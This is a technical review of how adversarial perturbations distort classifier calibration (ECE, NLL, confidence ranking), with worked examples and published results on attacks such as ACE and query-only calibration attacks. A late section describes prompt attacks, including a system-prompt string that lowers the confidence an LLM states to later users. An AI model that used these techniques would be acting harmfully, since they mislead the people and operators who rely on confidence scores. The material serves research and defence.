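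Temperature scaling can make the classifier less confident in its wrong prediction, the second class, but can't change that prediction. Dividing the attacked logits by 2 lowers the confidence to 0.75 and the NLL to 1.78, but the same temperature raises the NLL of the clean input from 0.07 to 0.31. Higher temperatures keep lowering the attacked NLL towards ln 3, or 1.10, which is the NLL when all three classes have the same probability. Fitting the temperature on successfully attacked inputs like this one would therefore produce a classifier that gives all classes nearly equal probabilities, even for clean inputs.

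### The scores when every prediction is wrong

Strong attacks on undefended networks often bring accuracy close to zero, and ECE and NLL then both become much simpler. If every prediction is wrong, the accuracy in every bin is zero, so

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · conf(m) = mean confidence

The choice of bins no longer matters, and ECE contains no information beyond the average confidence. ECE also can't reach zero, because a K-class model's confidence is at least 1/K.

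A wrong prediction leaves the true class with at most half of the probability, so the NLL is at least ln 2, or 0.69. A more precise version uses the confidence p̂. The true class can have neither more than p̂ nor more than 1 − p̂, so

−ln p_y ≥ −ln min(p̂, 1 − p̂)

The right-hand side is smallest at p̂ = 0.5. When all predictions are wrong, the best possible NLL therefore comes from splitting the probability between the true class and one wrong class, whereas the best possible ECE comes from spreading it over all the classes. With more than two classes these are different forecasts, and the two scores can rank models in opposite orders. Here are four ten-class models that are wrong on every input:

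| Forecast on each input | NLL | ECE | Full Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on a wrong class, 0.49 on the true one | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Almost uniform | 2.30 | about 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 on the true class, 0.111 on each of the others | 6.91 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.001 on the true class, 0.99 on one wrong class | 6.91 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The first model has the best NLL, and the near-uniform model has the best ECE. If a program rejects answers with confidence below 0.5, the near-uniform model is safer because all its answers will be rejected. The first model is better for a person who looks at the two most likely classes, since these always include the true class.

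The last two rows have the same NLL but very different ECEs, so a high NLL doesn't prove that a model was overconfident. The reverse inference is sound. The function −ln(1 − p̂) curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average confidence. When every prediction is wrong, this gives

NLL ≥ −ln(1 − ECE)

An ECE of 0.90 thus guarantees an NLL of at least 2.30, the NLL of uniform guessing among ten classes. With two classes, the conflict also disappears for individual inputs, because the true class gets probability 1 − p̂, so more confidence in the wrong class always raises the NLL.

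### Why attacks that maximise the loss end in confident errors

Standard PGD maximises −ln p_y. The third row of the table shows that, with more than two classes, a large loss doesn't require a confident error. The attack could lower the true class's probability and spread the difference among all the other classes. The gradient explains why this seldom happens.

The derivative of −ln p_y with respect to the true class's logit is p_y − 1, and with respect to any other logit z_k it is p_k. To raise the loss, the attack should lower the true logit and raise every other logit in proportion to the probability that class already has. For the clean input above, the derivatives are −0.064 for the true class, 0.047 for the second and 0.017 for the third, so the second class gets 73% of the upward push. At the attacked logits, the derivatives are −0.953, 0.943 and 0.010, and the second class's share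 rises to 99%, because the push concentrates on whichever wrong class takes the lead.

The change of label doesn't slow the attack either. The loss keeps rising as p_y approaches zero, and PGD uses only the sign of the input gradient, so its step size doesn't depend on the gradient's magnitude. AutoAttack's versions of PGD adjust their step size, but not in response to the label. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), they start with a step of twice the perturbation budget ε and halve it when fewer than about 75% of recent steps have increased the objective, or when the best value has stopped improving. A larger budget lets the attack move further past the decision boundary.

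Recent experiments on undefended networks agree with this account. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, attacked 14 CIFAR-10 models with PGD and compared the models' confidence on clean and attacked images. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen clean image has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one. It would be 0.5 if the attack had no effect on confidence. The AUROC was 0.370 at an L∞ budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the attacked image had the higher confidence in about 98% of such pairs.

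In a further test on four of these models, plain PGD changed 98% of predictions at 4/255 and nearly all of them at 8/255. ECE then nearly equals the mean confidence, which was evidently higher than on clean images. The few predictions that were still correct at 4/255 usually had lower confidence than the wrong ones (the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions by confidence was 0.10). This makes sense if the attack pushed the images that were still classified correctly towards the boundary and the others far beyond it. In such a set, higher confidence tends to mean lower accuracy, and no correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores can fix that.

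*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions of the classes. AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 cut CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% to 2.5%, and its predictive uncertainty was often lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. The same trend appeared on several other data sets.

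Direct measurements of calibration against ε for undefended image classifiers seem to be rare in recent work. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, give one for a ResNet18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They use a signed form of ECE, in which overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel. Under PGD it was already 0.85 at ε = 0.02, or about 5/255. Ordinary ECE can't be smaller than the signed figure, so it was at least 0.85 too, and accuracy was at most 15%. The NLL must have been at least −ln 0.15, or 1.90. (If some predictions were right, the wrong ones needed even more confidence to produce the same gap, which raises this minimum.)

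However, the paper is an unfinished draft with empty results tables. Its formula subtracts confidence from accuracy, so positive values should mean underconfidence, but its text treats them as overconfidence. If the formula is correct as written, the network would be badly underconfident under PGD and at least 85% accurate, which is hardly credible. The figure is consistent with the results of Kalita and Singh but is weak evidence for them.

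### Why minimum-distance attacks stop with low confidence

The Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 settles just beyond the halfway row of the first table, and a larger κ makes it continue until the wrong class's logit leads by κ. If the true class and that wrong class hold nearly all of the probability,

confidence ≈ e^κ / (1 + e^κ) and NLL ≈ ln(1 + e^κ)

With κ = 0, the confidence is about 0.50 and the NLL about 0.69. They rise to 0.95 and 3.05 with κ = 3, and to 0.993 and 5.01 with κ = 5. All of these attacks succeed, so the choice of κ largely determines the calibration score.

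In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) used κ = 0 to attack 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attack fooled both of their ordinary convolutional networks on every image. The NLL on the attacked images was 0.718 for the smaller network and 0.725 for the deeper one, barely above the minimum of 0.69 for wrong predictions and far below the 2.30 of a uniform guess.

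The smaller network's ECE can be estimated from its NLL of 0.718. The geometric mean of the probability given to the true class was e^(−0.718), or 0.488, so the ordinary mean was at least 0.488. The top class had at least as much probability as the true class, and at most what the true class left over, so the mean confidence was between 0.488 and 0.512. Because accuracy was zero, ECE equaled the mean confidence, about 0.50. If PGD had fooled the same network every time with a confidence of 0.99, accuracy would still have been zero, but ECE would have been 0.99.

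In their CIFAR-10 experiments, an ordinary network had a clean test error of 23.1% and an NLL of 1.235. On 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly, the Carlini–Wagner attack raised the error to 100%, yet the NLL was only 0.788. The network's NLL was better on these attacked images than on the ordinary test set because some of its mistakes on the test set were very confident. NLL alone would not reveal that the attack had succeeded on every image.

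An attack's name doesn't always indicate its stopping rule. Lu and colleagues also found lower uncertainty under an attack they call CW, after Carlini and Wagner, but they ran it within a fixed budget of 1/255. An attack that keeps increasing the wrong class's lead until it has used up a budget will behave much more like PGD than like a search for the nearest boundary, so their result need not contradict the argument above. AutoAttack is a mixture, since its FAB component looks for a minimum distance and its PGD components do not. When AutoAttack changes an image's predicted label, the classifier's confidence may depend on which component changed it.

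### An early study of error, likelihood and entropy against ε

Bradshaw and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples succeed partly because an ordinary final layer becomes more confident as an input moves away from the decision boundary, even where there was no training data. They ran these attacks to test a network that replaces this layer with a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on how similar an input's features are to a set of reference points. With the similarity function they used, the influence of these points fades with distance, so a very unfamiliar input should get roughly equal probabilities for all classes.

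Bradshaw and colleagues plotted error rate, log-likelihood and predictive entropy against ε for FGSM, the single-step attack. On MNIST, the hybrid's error rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's when each was tested on images computed against it. They cautioned that this might not mean the hybrid was more robust. They suggest that, for a strongly curved model, a single step may move the image away from its own class without moving it towards any other, so the likelihood falls but the predicted label stays correct.

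They therefore also tested the hybrid on adversarial images computed against the small ordinary network. The hybrid had lower error and a better likelihood than that network, but was only about level with the deeper ordinary network on both measures. Its entropy climbed towards the maximum as ε grew, as one would want on unfamiliar inputs. However, it did worse on these transferred images than on images computed against the hybrid itself. An attacker with full access to the hybrid could have used the transferred images too, so the direct attack had missed more damaging perturbations within the same budget.

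FGSM worked much better against the hybrid on CIFAR-10. The hybrid's error and likelihood still deteriorated less than the ordinary network's, but Bradshaw and colleagues describe both models as very fragile.

The likelihood comparison also favours the hybrid for a reason that has little to do with uncertainty. Its output function reserves a small probability β for error and divides it among the classes it doesn't predict. With ten classes and β = 0.001, every class gets at least 0.00011, so the NLL on one input can't exceed 9.1, whereas an ordinary network's NLL has no such limit. In some CIFAR-10 experiments, β was learned during training and came out at about 0.04, which lowered the limit to 5.4. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this change alone improved the hybrid's NLL from 1.612 to 1.09, while its error rate hardly changed (22.3% and 22.5%).

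The Carlini–Wagner attack failed to fool the hybrid on 381 of 1,000 MNIST images and 207 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but it never failed against the ordinary networks. When it did fool the hybrid, it needed larger perturbations on average than it did against the ordinary networks. Bradshaw and colleagues used the attack's default settings and warn that tuning might have made it more effective. The attack also works on logits, which a Gaussian process doesn't produce, so they had to reconstruct differences between logits from the output probabilities. Those probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which may have made the gradients too small for the attack to follow.

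Failed attacks also complicate the comparison of scores. On the 619 MNIST images where the attack succeeded, the hybrid's NLL was 0.828, which is worse than the small network's 0.718. If we treat the other 381 images as unchanged and assign them the hybrid's clean NLL of 0.038, its average over all 1,000 images is 0.53 and the ranking reverses. Both averages are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

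These attacks are weak by current standards. FGSM takes one step, the Carlini–Wagner attack was not tuned, and no attack was designed specifically for the Gaussian process. The study shows that likelihood and entropy can behave quite differently from accuracy as ε grows, but it is poor evidence that such hybrids are robust. Feng and colleagues later ran harder tests on Bayesian networks.

### Adversarial examples as training data for calibration

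In *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, Tomani and Buettner (2020) used FGSM to improve calibration rather than to test it. At each training step, their method picks one of ten values of ε between 0 and 0.45 and makes an attacked copy of each example in the batch. It sorts the predictions on these copies into ten confidence bins and computes the accuracy of each bin. A penalty then moves the confidence on each copy towards the accuracy of its bin. Unlike adversarial training, the method does not train the network to classify the attacked copies correctly. A separate penalty rewards spreading probability evenly over the wrong classes.

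When the network misclassifies most of the attacked copies, low confidence minimises the first penalty, just as it minimises ECE at zero accuracy. Tomani and Buettner hoped that a network trained this way would also be less confident on other unfamiliar inputs. They tested it on nine kinds of image change that were absent from its training, each at ten strengths. Its mean ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.127, compared with 0.329 for an ordinary network with dropout and 0.178 for a deep ensemble. Clean accuracy was almost the same for all three (86.6%, 87.2% and 86.8%). On MNIST, its NLL was also significantly lower than that of most alternatives when the changes were large.

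None of these tests involved an attack, so we can't infer the ECE under FGSM from them, let alone under PGD. Zooming or corrupting an image lowers accuracy, but these changes aren't chosen to produce a confident error. On MNIST, Tomani and Buettner found that entropy increased with the strength of the change for every method they compared. The poorly calibrated models were overconfident because their entropy rose too slowly to match the loss of accuracy. PGD, by contrast, can make an undefended network more confident than it was on the clean image.

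## Can an attack ruin calibration and leave accuracy unchanged?

A label attack lowers accuracy, so anyone who checks a sample of the model's answers may notice it. A confidence attack changes only the probabilities. If F(x) is the class that the model predicts for input x, the attacker solves

maximise J(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + δ) = F(x)

J is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, and it can be any function of the probabilities, such as the NLL or the confidence. The second condition prevents any answer from changing between right and wrong, so accuracy stays the same, while NLL, ECE and the Brier score can all change.

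Suppose a hospital uses a two-class model on 100 scans and sends a doctor every scan for which the model's confidence is below 0.8. The model is right on 80 scans, each with confidence 0.9, and wrong on 20, each with confidence 0.6, so the doctor reviews only the 20 mistakes. An attacker then lowers the model's confidence in the right answers to 0.55 and raises its confidence in the wrong ones to 0.95. Accuracy is still 80%, but ECE rises from 0.20 to 0.55 and NLL from 0.27 to 1.08. The doctor now reviews the 80 correct diagnoses and none of the mistakes.

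The attack leaves correct predictions correct, so with K classes the NLL on each of them can't exceed ln K, while the NLL on a wrong prediction has no upper limit. In the hospital example, the misclassified scans are a fifth of the total but account for more than half of the NLL after the attack.

### Reversing the order of confidence

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced such an attack, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation). It computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the input and keeps only the signs, as FGSM does. If the model's prediction is right, ACE subtracts ε times these signs from the input to lower the confidence. If the prediction is wrong, it adds them to raise the confidence. Whenever the step changes the predicted class, ACE halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times.

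ACE can work with much smaller perturbations than a label attack because the input doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. It can also succeed partially, since a selective classifier performs worse as soon as one wrong answer moves above one right answer in the confidence ranking.

Galil and El-Yaniv measured this damage with the risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk (the error rate among answered inputs) against coverage (the share answered). The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all coverages. For a model with error rate e, a random order of confidence gives an area of about e. In the worst order, every wrong answer comes before every right one. The risk is then 1 up to a coverage of e and e/c at any larger coverage c, so the area is

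e + e · ln(1/e)

The table gives Galil and El-Yaniv's results on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The attacker had full access to each network. AdvProp is a training method that adds adversarial examples to improve recognition of ordinary images. The last column comes from the formula above.

| Network (accuracy) | ε | Area under the curve | NLL | Full Brier score | Worst possible area |
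|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (76.0%) | 0 | 0.070 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.582 |
| | 0.0005 | 0.269 | 1.64 | 0.56 | |
| | 0.005 | 0.555 | 3.24 | 0.72 | |
| EfficientNetB0 (77.7%) | 0 | 0.069 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.558 |
| | 0.0005 | 0.292 | 1.42 | 0.52 | |
| | 0.005 | 0.553 | 2.84 | 0.82 | |
| EfficientNetB0 with AdvProp (76.6%) | 0 | 0.073 | 1.01 | 0.34 | 0.574 |
| | 0.0005 | 0.145 | 1.21 | 0.43 | |
| | 0.005 | 0.570 | 2.54 | 0.79 | |

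At ε = 0.005, or about 1.3/255, ranking answers by confidence is close to the worst possible ranking. Almost all of EfficientNetB0's most confident 20% of answers are wrong. Even at ε = 0.0005, ranking the two ordinary networks' answers by confidence is worse than ranking them at random. However, that budget is about an eighth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding the pixels would remove the perturbation. The result at this smaller budget therefore applies only to an attacker who can feed unrounded values to the network.

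Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that adversarial training gives no significant protection. The table supports this at the larger budget, but at ε = 0.0005 the AdvProp network's area is half the ordinary network's. AdvProp is also a poor test of adversarial training in general, because it is designed to improve accuracy on clean images.

The attack also works without access to the victim's weights. The attacker then computes the gradients on ten other ResNet50 networks and queries the victim only for its predicted class. With ε = 0.005, the area rose to 0.437 for a ResNet50 victim but only to 0.185 for EfficientNetB0, which has a different architecture from the ten networks. Making ε ten times larger raised the area for EfficientNetB0 to 0.301, which is worse than a random order would give.

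Other uncertainty scores gave little protection at ε = 0.005. An ensemble of ten ResNet50 networks had half the area of a single network at ε = 0.0005 (0.134 against 0.269), but its area was only slightly smaller at ε = 0.005 (0.511 against 0.555). Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several passes with random parts of the network switched off, made almost no difference for MobileNetV2. SelectiveNet has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to answer. With a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10, the attack raised its error rate on answered inputs from 0.67% to 8.29%. Answering every input would have given a lower error rate of 6.46%.

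ACE needs the true label of every input to determine whether to raise or lower the confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this weakness and suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels. An attacker may not need them, however. Someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every "approve" decision and lower that of every "reject" decision, whether or not the decisions are correct.

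### Four variants, and attacks that improve ECE

Emde and colleagues generalised ACE by replacing the confidence with the cross-entropy loss and the single step with up to 100 steps of PGD. Their attacker solves

maximise η · CE(f(x + δ), ω) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and F(x + δ) = F(x)

Here f gives the class probabilities, and CE(f, ω) is the negative logarithm of the probability f assigns to class ω. The attacker sets η to +1 or −1 and ω to the true class y or the predicted class ŷ, which makes four attacks. The attacker doesn't need true labels when ω = ŷ.

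The table gives the ECE, in per cent, of two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at an L∞ budget of 2/255. Emde and colleagues used AdaECE, the version in which each bin holds the same number of predictions.

| Attack (η, ω) | Effect on the probabilities | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| (+1, y) | Lowers the true class | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| (−1, y) | Raises the true class | 1.06 | 7.36 |
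| (+1, ŷ) | Lowers the confidence | 25.17 | 13.54 |
| (−1, ŷ) | Raises the confidence | 23.72 | 0.91 |

The first attack is close to ACE. Lowering the true class's probability lowers confidence when the prediction is right and usually raises confidence when it is wrong. This attack does by far the most damage to the standard network, raising its ECE from 3.70% to 47.23%. The (+1, ŷ) attack does the most damage to the adversarially trained network, raising its ECE from 9.03% to 13.54%.

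The standard network's accuracy helps explain the other figures in its column. Galil and El-Yaniv measured 76% accuracy for what appears to be the same pretrained network. If an attack raises every confidence to nearly 1, ECE becomes the error rate, about 24%, and can't go much higher. The (−1, ŷ) attack gives 23.72% at 2/255 and 23.73% at 3/255, so it had evidently reached that maximum.

Lowering every confidence could in principle do more harm. If confidence were 1/1,000 on every image, ECE would be about 76%, but the (+1, ŷ) attack raised it to only 25.17%. ECE is at least as large as the overall gap between accuracy and mean confidence, so the mean confidence was at least 0.51. An attack that stopped when the top two classes were nearly tied would produce about that value.

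Two of the attacks improved calibration. The (−1, ŷ) attack cut the adversarially trained network's ECE from 9.03% to 0.91%. That network was underconfident on clean images, as adversarially trained networks often are, and the attack raised its confidence to roughly the level of its accuracy. With a budget of 3/255, the ECE was 3.42%, presumably because the attack had raised confidence above accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the same attack lowered another adversarially trained network's ECE from 20.69% to 11.92%.

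A low ECE therefore doesn't prove that the inputs are clean, or even that the confidence scores are still useful. If the attacker in the hospital example had set the confidence on all 100 scans to 0.8, ECE would have fallen from 0.20 to zero, and the doctor would have had no way to tell which scans to review. NLL would have risen from 0.27 to 0.50, because it also measures refinement.

The (−1, y) attack can also do the opposite, making ECE worse but the scores more useful. It lowered the standard network's ECE to 1.06% at 2/255 but raised it to 10.62% at 3/255. If it had pushed every right answer to a confidence of 1 and left the wrong answers, 24% of the total, at 0.45, ECE would be 0.24 × 0.45, or about 11%. Yet a threshold of 0.5 would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

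### The cost to a lender

A lender that sets interest rates by estimated risk can lose money from an attack that changes none of the predicted classes. If defaulters repay nothing, the break-even interest rate on a loan with default probability p is p/(1 − p). For an applicant whose true default probability is 10%, that rate is 11.1%. Suppose a perturbed application lowers the model's estimate to 2%. The prediction is still "will repay", but the lender charges about 2.0% and loses about 8.2 on average for every 100 it lends. If the attack instead raises the estimate from a correct 2% to 10%, the lender asks for 11.1% and the customer goes to a competitor.

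Emde and colleagues describe both losses and a third. Operators of safety-critical systems monitor calibration as well as accuracy and may withdraw a model when either looks abnormal. An attacker could therefore force a shutdown by raising the calibration error, even if a defence fully protects the predicted labels. To counter this, Emde and colleagues propose worst-case bounds on calibration and a corresponding training method.

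### Attacks that only query the model

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) defines four attacks by their effect on confidence. The underconfidence attack narrows the gap in probability between the predicted class and the runner-up, and the overconfidence attack pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1. The maximum miscalibration attack, much like ACE, applies the underconfidence attack to correct predictions and the overconfidence attack to wrong ones. The random confidence attack moves the confidence on each input towards a random target between 1/K and 1, so it needs no true labels.

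For maximum miscalibration, they prove an upper limit on ECE. If a share q of the answers is right, the worst case puts those answers at a confidence of 1/K and the wrong ones at 1, which gives

ECE = q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q/K

Their main experiments adapt Square Attack, the random search that also forms part of AutoAttack. The search proposes a change to the image, queries the model, and keeps the change only if it improves the objective and leaves the predicted class alone. These are the results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

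| Attack | Mean queries per image | ECE | KS error | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.052 | 0.035 | 0.916 |
| Underconfidence | 74 | 0.540 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| Overconfidence | 16 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.996 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 73 | 0.606 | 0.497 | 0.502 |
| Random confidence | 69 | 0.558 | 0.461 | 0.514 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error measures calibration without bins. It sorts the predictions by confidence, keeps a running total of correctness minus confidence, and reports the total's largest absolute value divided by the number of predictions. Underconfident and overconfident predictions can cancel in this total, which is why the KS error differs from ECE under maximum miscalibration. The total rises over the right answers, which now have low confidence, and then falls over the wrong ones. The KS error records only the peak, whereas ECE adds both parts. The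 difference of 0.109 is close to the error rate of 0.119, as expected if the wrong answers ended with a confidence of about 0.9.

The limit from the formula is 0.991, well above the 0.606 that the attack achieved. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of iterations. The attack's objective may be another cause. The underconfidence attack stops when the predicted class leads the runner-up by less than 0.01, which can happen when both are near 0.5. To reach a confidence of 1/100, it would have to make all 100 classes equally probable.

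A vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, was just as vulnerable. The maximum miscalibration attack raised its ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.064 to 0.616. The overconfidence attack lowered ECE from 0.064 to 0.043 because the network was underconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.882 and an accuracy of 0.935. The same attack also reduced ECE on Caltech-101 and a German traffic sign data set. These networks had ordinary training, so an attack can improve ECE even without adversarial training.

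Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. Starting from a confidence of about 0.9, the ResNet-50 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by 10 percentage points and 36.5 to raise it to about 0.99. The transformer needed 20 and 884. The softmax accounts for at least part of this difference. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the gap between the logits by 0.81, while raising it to 0.99 increases the gap by 2.40.

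Obadinma and colleagues also tested whether perturbations computed against the transformer affect other models. With a PGD version of the underconfidence attack, they raised the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.051 to 0.196. For an average of the two networks, ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048, despite a large loss of accuracy. The averaged model's mean confidence dropped from 0.920 to 0.637, and since its KS error was 0.014, its accuracy must have fallen to about the same level as its confidence. The attack had kept the labels fixed only for the transformer, so it acted as a label attack on the averaged model.

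### How far defences helped

Under the maximum miscalibration attack, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.643, slightly worse than with no defence. This is expected, because a single temperature can't lower confidence in wrong answers while raising it in right ones. PGD adversarial training lowered the attacked ECE to 0.431 but cut clean accuracy to 79%. Obadinma and colleagues' proposed method, which trains on calibration attacks, gave an attacked ECE of 0.504 and an accuracy of 84%.

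Calibration changed much less under attack in three highly robust networks from a public leaderboard. Their ECE was 0.137 to 0.190 on clean images and 0.209 to 0.248 on attacked ones. Obadinma and colleagues consider the networks unsuitable for uses that depend on calibration, because their ECE was already poor on clean images. Their accuracy was also only 62% to 69%.

The two best results on this task came from methods that adjust the outputs. AAA, which alters the model's scores to mislead query-based attackers, reached an ECE of 0.225. Compression scaling, a second proposal from Obadinma and colleagues, reached 0.218. It divides the confidence range into bins and maps each bin to a higher, narrower range. This relies on the assumption that most answers are right, so low confidence is usually a sign of attack. The mapping seems to preserve the order of the confidences. If so, wrong answers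 that the attack has placed above right ones will stay there, and the lower ECE would be of little use to someone deciding which answers to check.

Detectors designed for label attacks did worse at detecting calibration attacks. On CIFAR-100, the best of three detectors separated images altered by ordinary Square Attack from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00, but its AUROC was 0.716 for images altered by the maximum miscalibration attack.

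### Inverse adversarial examples

The attacks above often leave two classes nearly tied. Cheng and colleagues aim for a much lower confidence by minimising

CE(f(x + δ), y) + λ · CE(f(x + δ), uniform)

The first term favours the true class and the second favours equal probabilities for all classes. Setting the derivatives with respect to the logits to zero gives the probabilities at the minimum:

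true class: (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ)

every other class: (λ/K)/(1 + λ)

With ten classes and λ = 5, the true class gets a probability of 0.25 and each of the others gets 0.083. The classifier is right by a comfortable margin, but its confidence is half the 0.5 it would have in a two-way tie. In one ImageNet example, the attack lowered a network's confidence in "Samoyed" from 40.1% to 2.3% without changing the answer. A label attack with the same budget made the network predict the wrong breed with 76% confidence.

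This isn't strictly a confidence attack, because it can change the predicted class. It requires the predicted class to match the true class, not the original prediction, so the perturbation can correct a mistake. The objective only encourages this match, and accuracy fell as λ increased.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, a ResNet18 had a signed calibration score of −0.69. The paper treats negative values as underconfidence. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a gap of this size means the mean confidence was at most 0.31, in line with the theoretical 0.25. Images computed against one network had almost no effect on another, with scores after transfer all between 0.01 and 0.08, so none showed underconfidence.

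Cheng and colleagues then trained networks on these images with their true labels. In their plots, this gave the best resistance to the attack, and adding it to PGD adversarial training preserved robust accuracy. Networks trained to have low confidence on any perturbed image were more sensitive to the attack, because they learn to avoid only overconfidence. Their draft is unfinished, so these comparisons need independent confirmation.

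### The confidence that language models state

A language model can write a confidence score next to its answer, such as "B, 80%", which a user can read without access to the model's probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower this score by altering the prompt.

Some of their attacks remove each word of the question in turn, measure how much the stated confidence changes, and then replace the most influential words with synonyms or add typing errors. Others edit the question at random and keep the edits that work. A third kind appends a fixed string of words to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before any question. A genetic algorithm builds this string from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty. The string can lower the model's confidence on many later questions from innocent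 users.

The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old, on questions about general knowledge, medicine and multi-step reasoning. The synonym attack lowered stated confidence by an average of 5.8 percentage points. It succeeded on 29% of the questions, and the average drop on those was 18.5 points. Random substitutions, swaps and deletions lowered confidence by an average of 7.6 points, although deleting a word may also change the question's meaning.

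The effect depended heavily on how the prompt requested a confidence score. In one version, the model gave a confidence for each step of its reasoning and then an overall figure. Its scores were more cautious than with most of the other prompts, but this version was also the most vulnerable to the synonym attack, with an average drop of 11.7 points. The drop was only 2.0 points when the model reasoned step by step and gave a single number at the end.

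These attacks can change the model's answer as well as its stated confidence. The synonym attack changed 22% of the answers that were originally right and 35% of those that were wrong. An image classifier's predicted class changes exactly when another class overtakes it in probability, but a language model's stated confidence and its answer can each change without the other. Lower stated confidence may also bring an overconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy, so we can't tell from the drops alone whether ECE got worse. Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the defences they tried were ineffective or counterproductive.

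## Does adversarial training make confidence trustworthy under attack?

Adversarial training minimises the NLL on the worst perturbations its attack can find, so it shapes the network's probabilities as well as its labels. The resulting networks are usually much less confident when an attack causes an error. They also tend to be underconfident on clean images, and users can't tell from lower confidence alone which answers to distrust.

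### Why worst-case training produces hedging

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (published in 2026), derive the hedging for two classes, A and B. Let q be the true probability of class A at some input, p the probability that the network gives it on the clean input, and b the amount by which the attacker can shift the output in either direction. The attacker always lowers the probability of the true class, which leaves p − b when the label is A and 1 − p − b when it is B. The expected attacked NLL is

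−q ln(p − b) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p − b)

and setting its derivative to zero gives

p = q − b(2q − 1)

The best p therefore lies closer to one half than q does. With q = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the network should output 0.82 on the clean input. If it output the true probability of 0.9, the attacker could push class B's probability to zero whenever B was the label, and the expected attacked NLL would be infinite. With an output of 0.82, it is 0.55.

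The formula treats b as fixed, but adversarial training also makes b smaller, and that reduction probably matters more for confidence under attack. Suppose an attacker can move an undefended network's output from 0.9 to 0.1, so that it predicts B with 90% confidence. The hedged network's output falls only from 0.82 to 0.72, so it still predicts A.

Most photographs have an unambiguous label, so q is close to 1 and the two-class argument explains little about them. Hedging can still arise there because the network can't classify every attacked training image. If it gets about half of them right and can't tell which half, it lowers its loss by reporting a confidence of about 0.5 on all of them. The clean images lie inside the same perturbation balls, where training discourages the output from changing much. Their confidence therefore stays modest too, even if the network classifies 85% of them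 correctly. (In the two-point game against an attacker who chooses last, the best forecast was likewise 0.5.)

Ledda and colleagues then consider an attacker who targets the predictive entropy directly, either raising it to overload a human reviewer with cases or lowering it to get a doubtful input accepted. They define the uncertainty span as the gap between the highest and lowest entropy within the budget, and argue that adversarial training narrows it. They conclude from this theory and from tests on public robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that defending the labels also protects the uncertainty estimates, with no separate defence. However, a narrow span isn't enough to make an estimate useful, because a network that gives every input the same probabilities has a span of zero, but its entropy can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

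### The first comparisons of robust and standard networks

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, collected 71 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and trained a standard counterpart for each architecture. They define overconfidence, o, as the mean confidence in wrong predictions, and underconfidence, u, as the mean of one minus the confidence in right ones. The two are linked to ECE by

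|o · P(wrong) − u · P(right)| ≤ ECE

The left-hand side is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. For a network with 90% accuracy, o = 0.8 and u = 0.02, the gap is only 0.06 because mistakes are rare. If an attack cuts accuracy to 10% and leaves o and u unchanged, the gap grows to 0.72. A network can therefore have a low ECE on clean inputs even if it is severely overconfident in its mistakes, and the ECE rises when an attack makes those mistakes common.

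On CIFAR-10, the standard networks were highly confident in both right and wrong predictions, and under PGD they were more confident when wrong than when right. The robust networks were less confident throughout, and mostly remained more confident when right than when wrong. Under Square Attack, which most of the robust networks had not been trained against, their mean confidence barely changed, while the standard networks' mean confidence fluctuated heavily. But Grabinski and colleagues also report that under unfamiliar attacks, confidence predicted errors about as poorly in robust networks as in standard ones.

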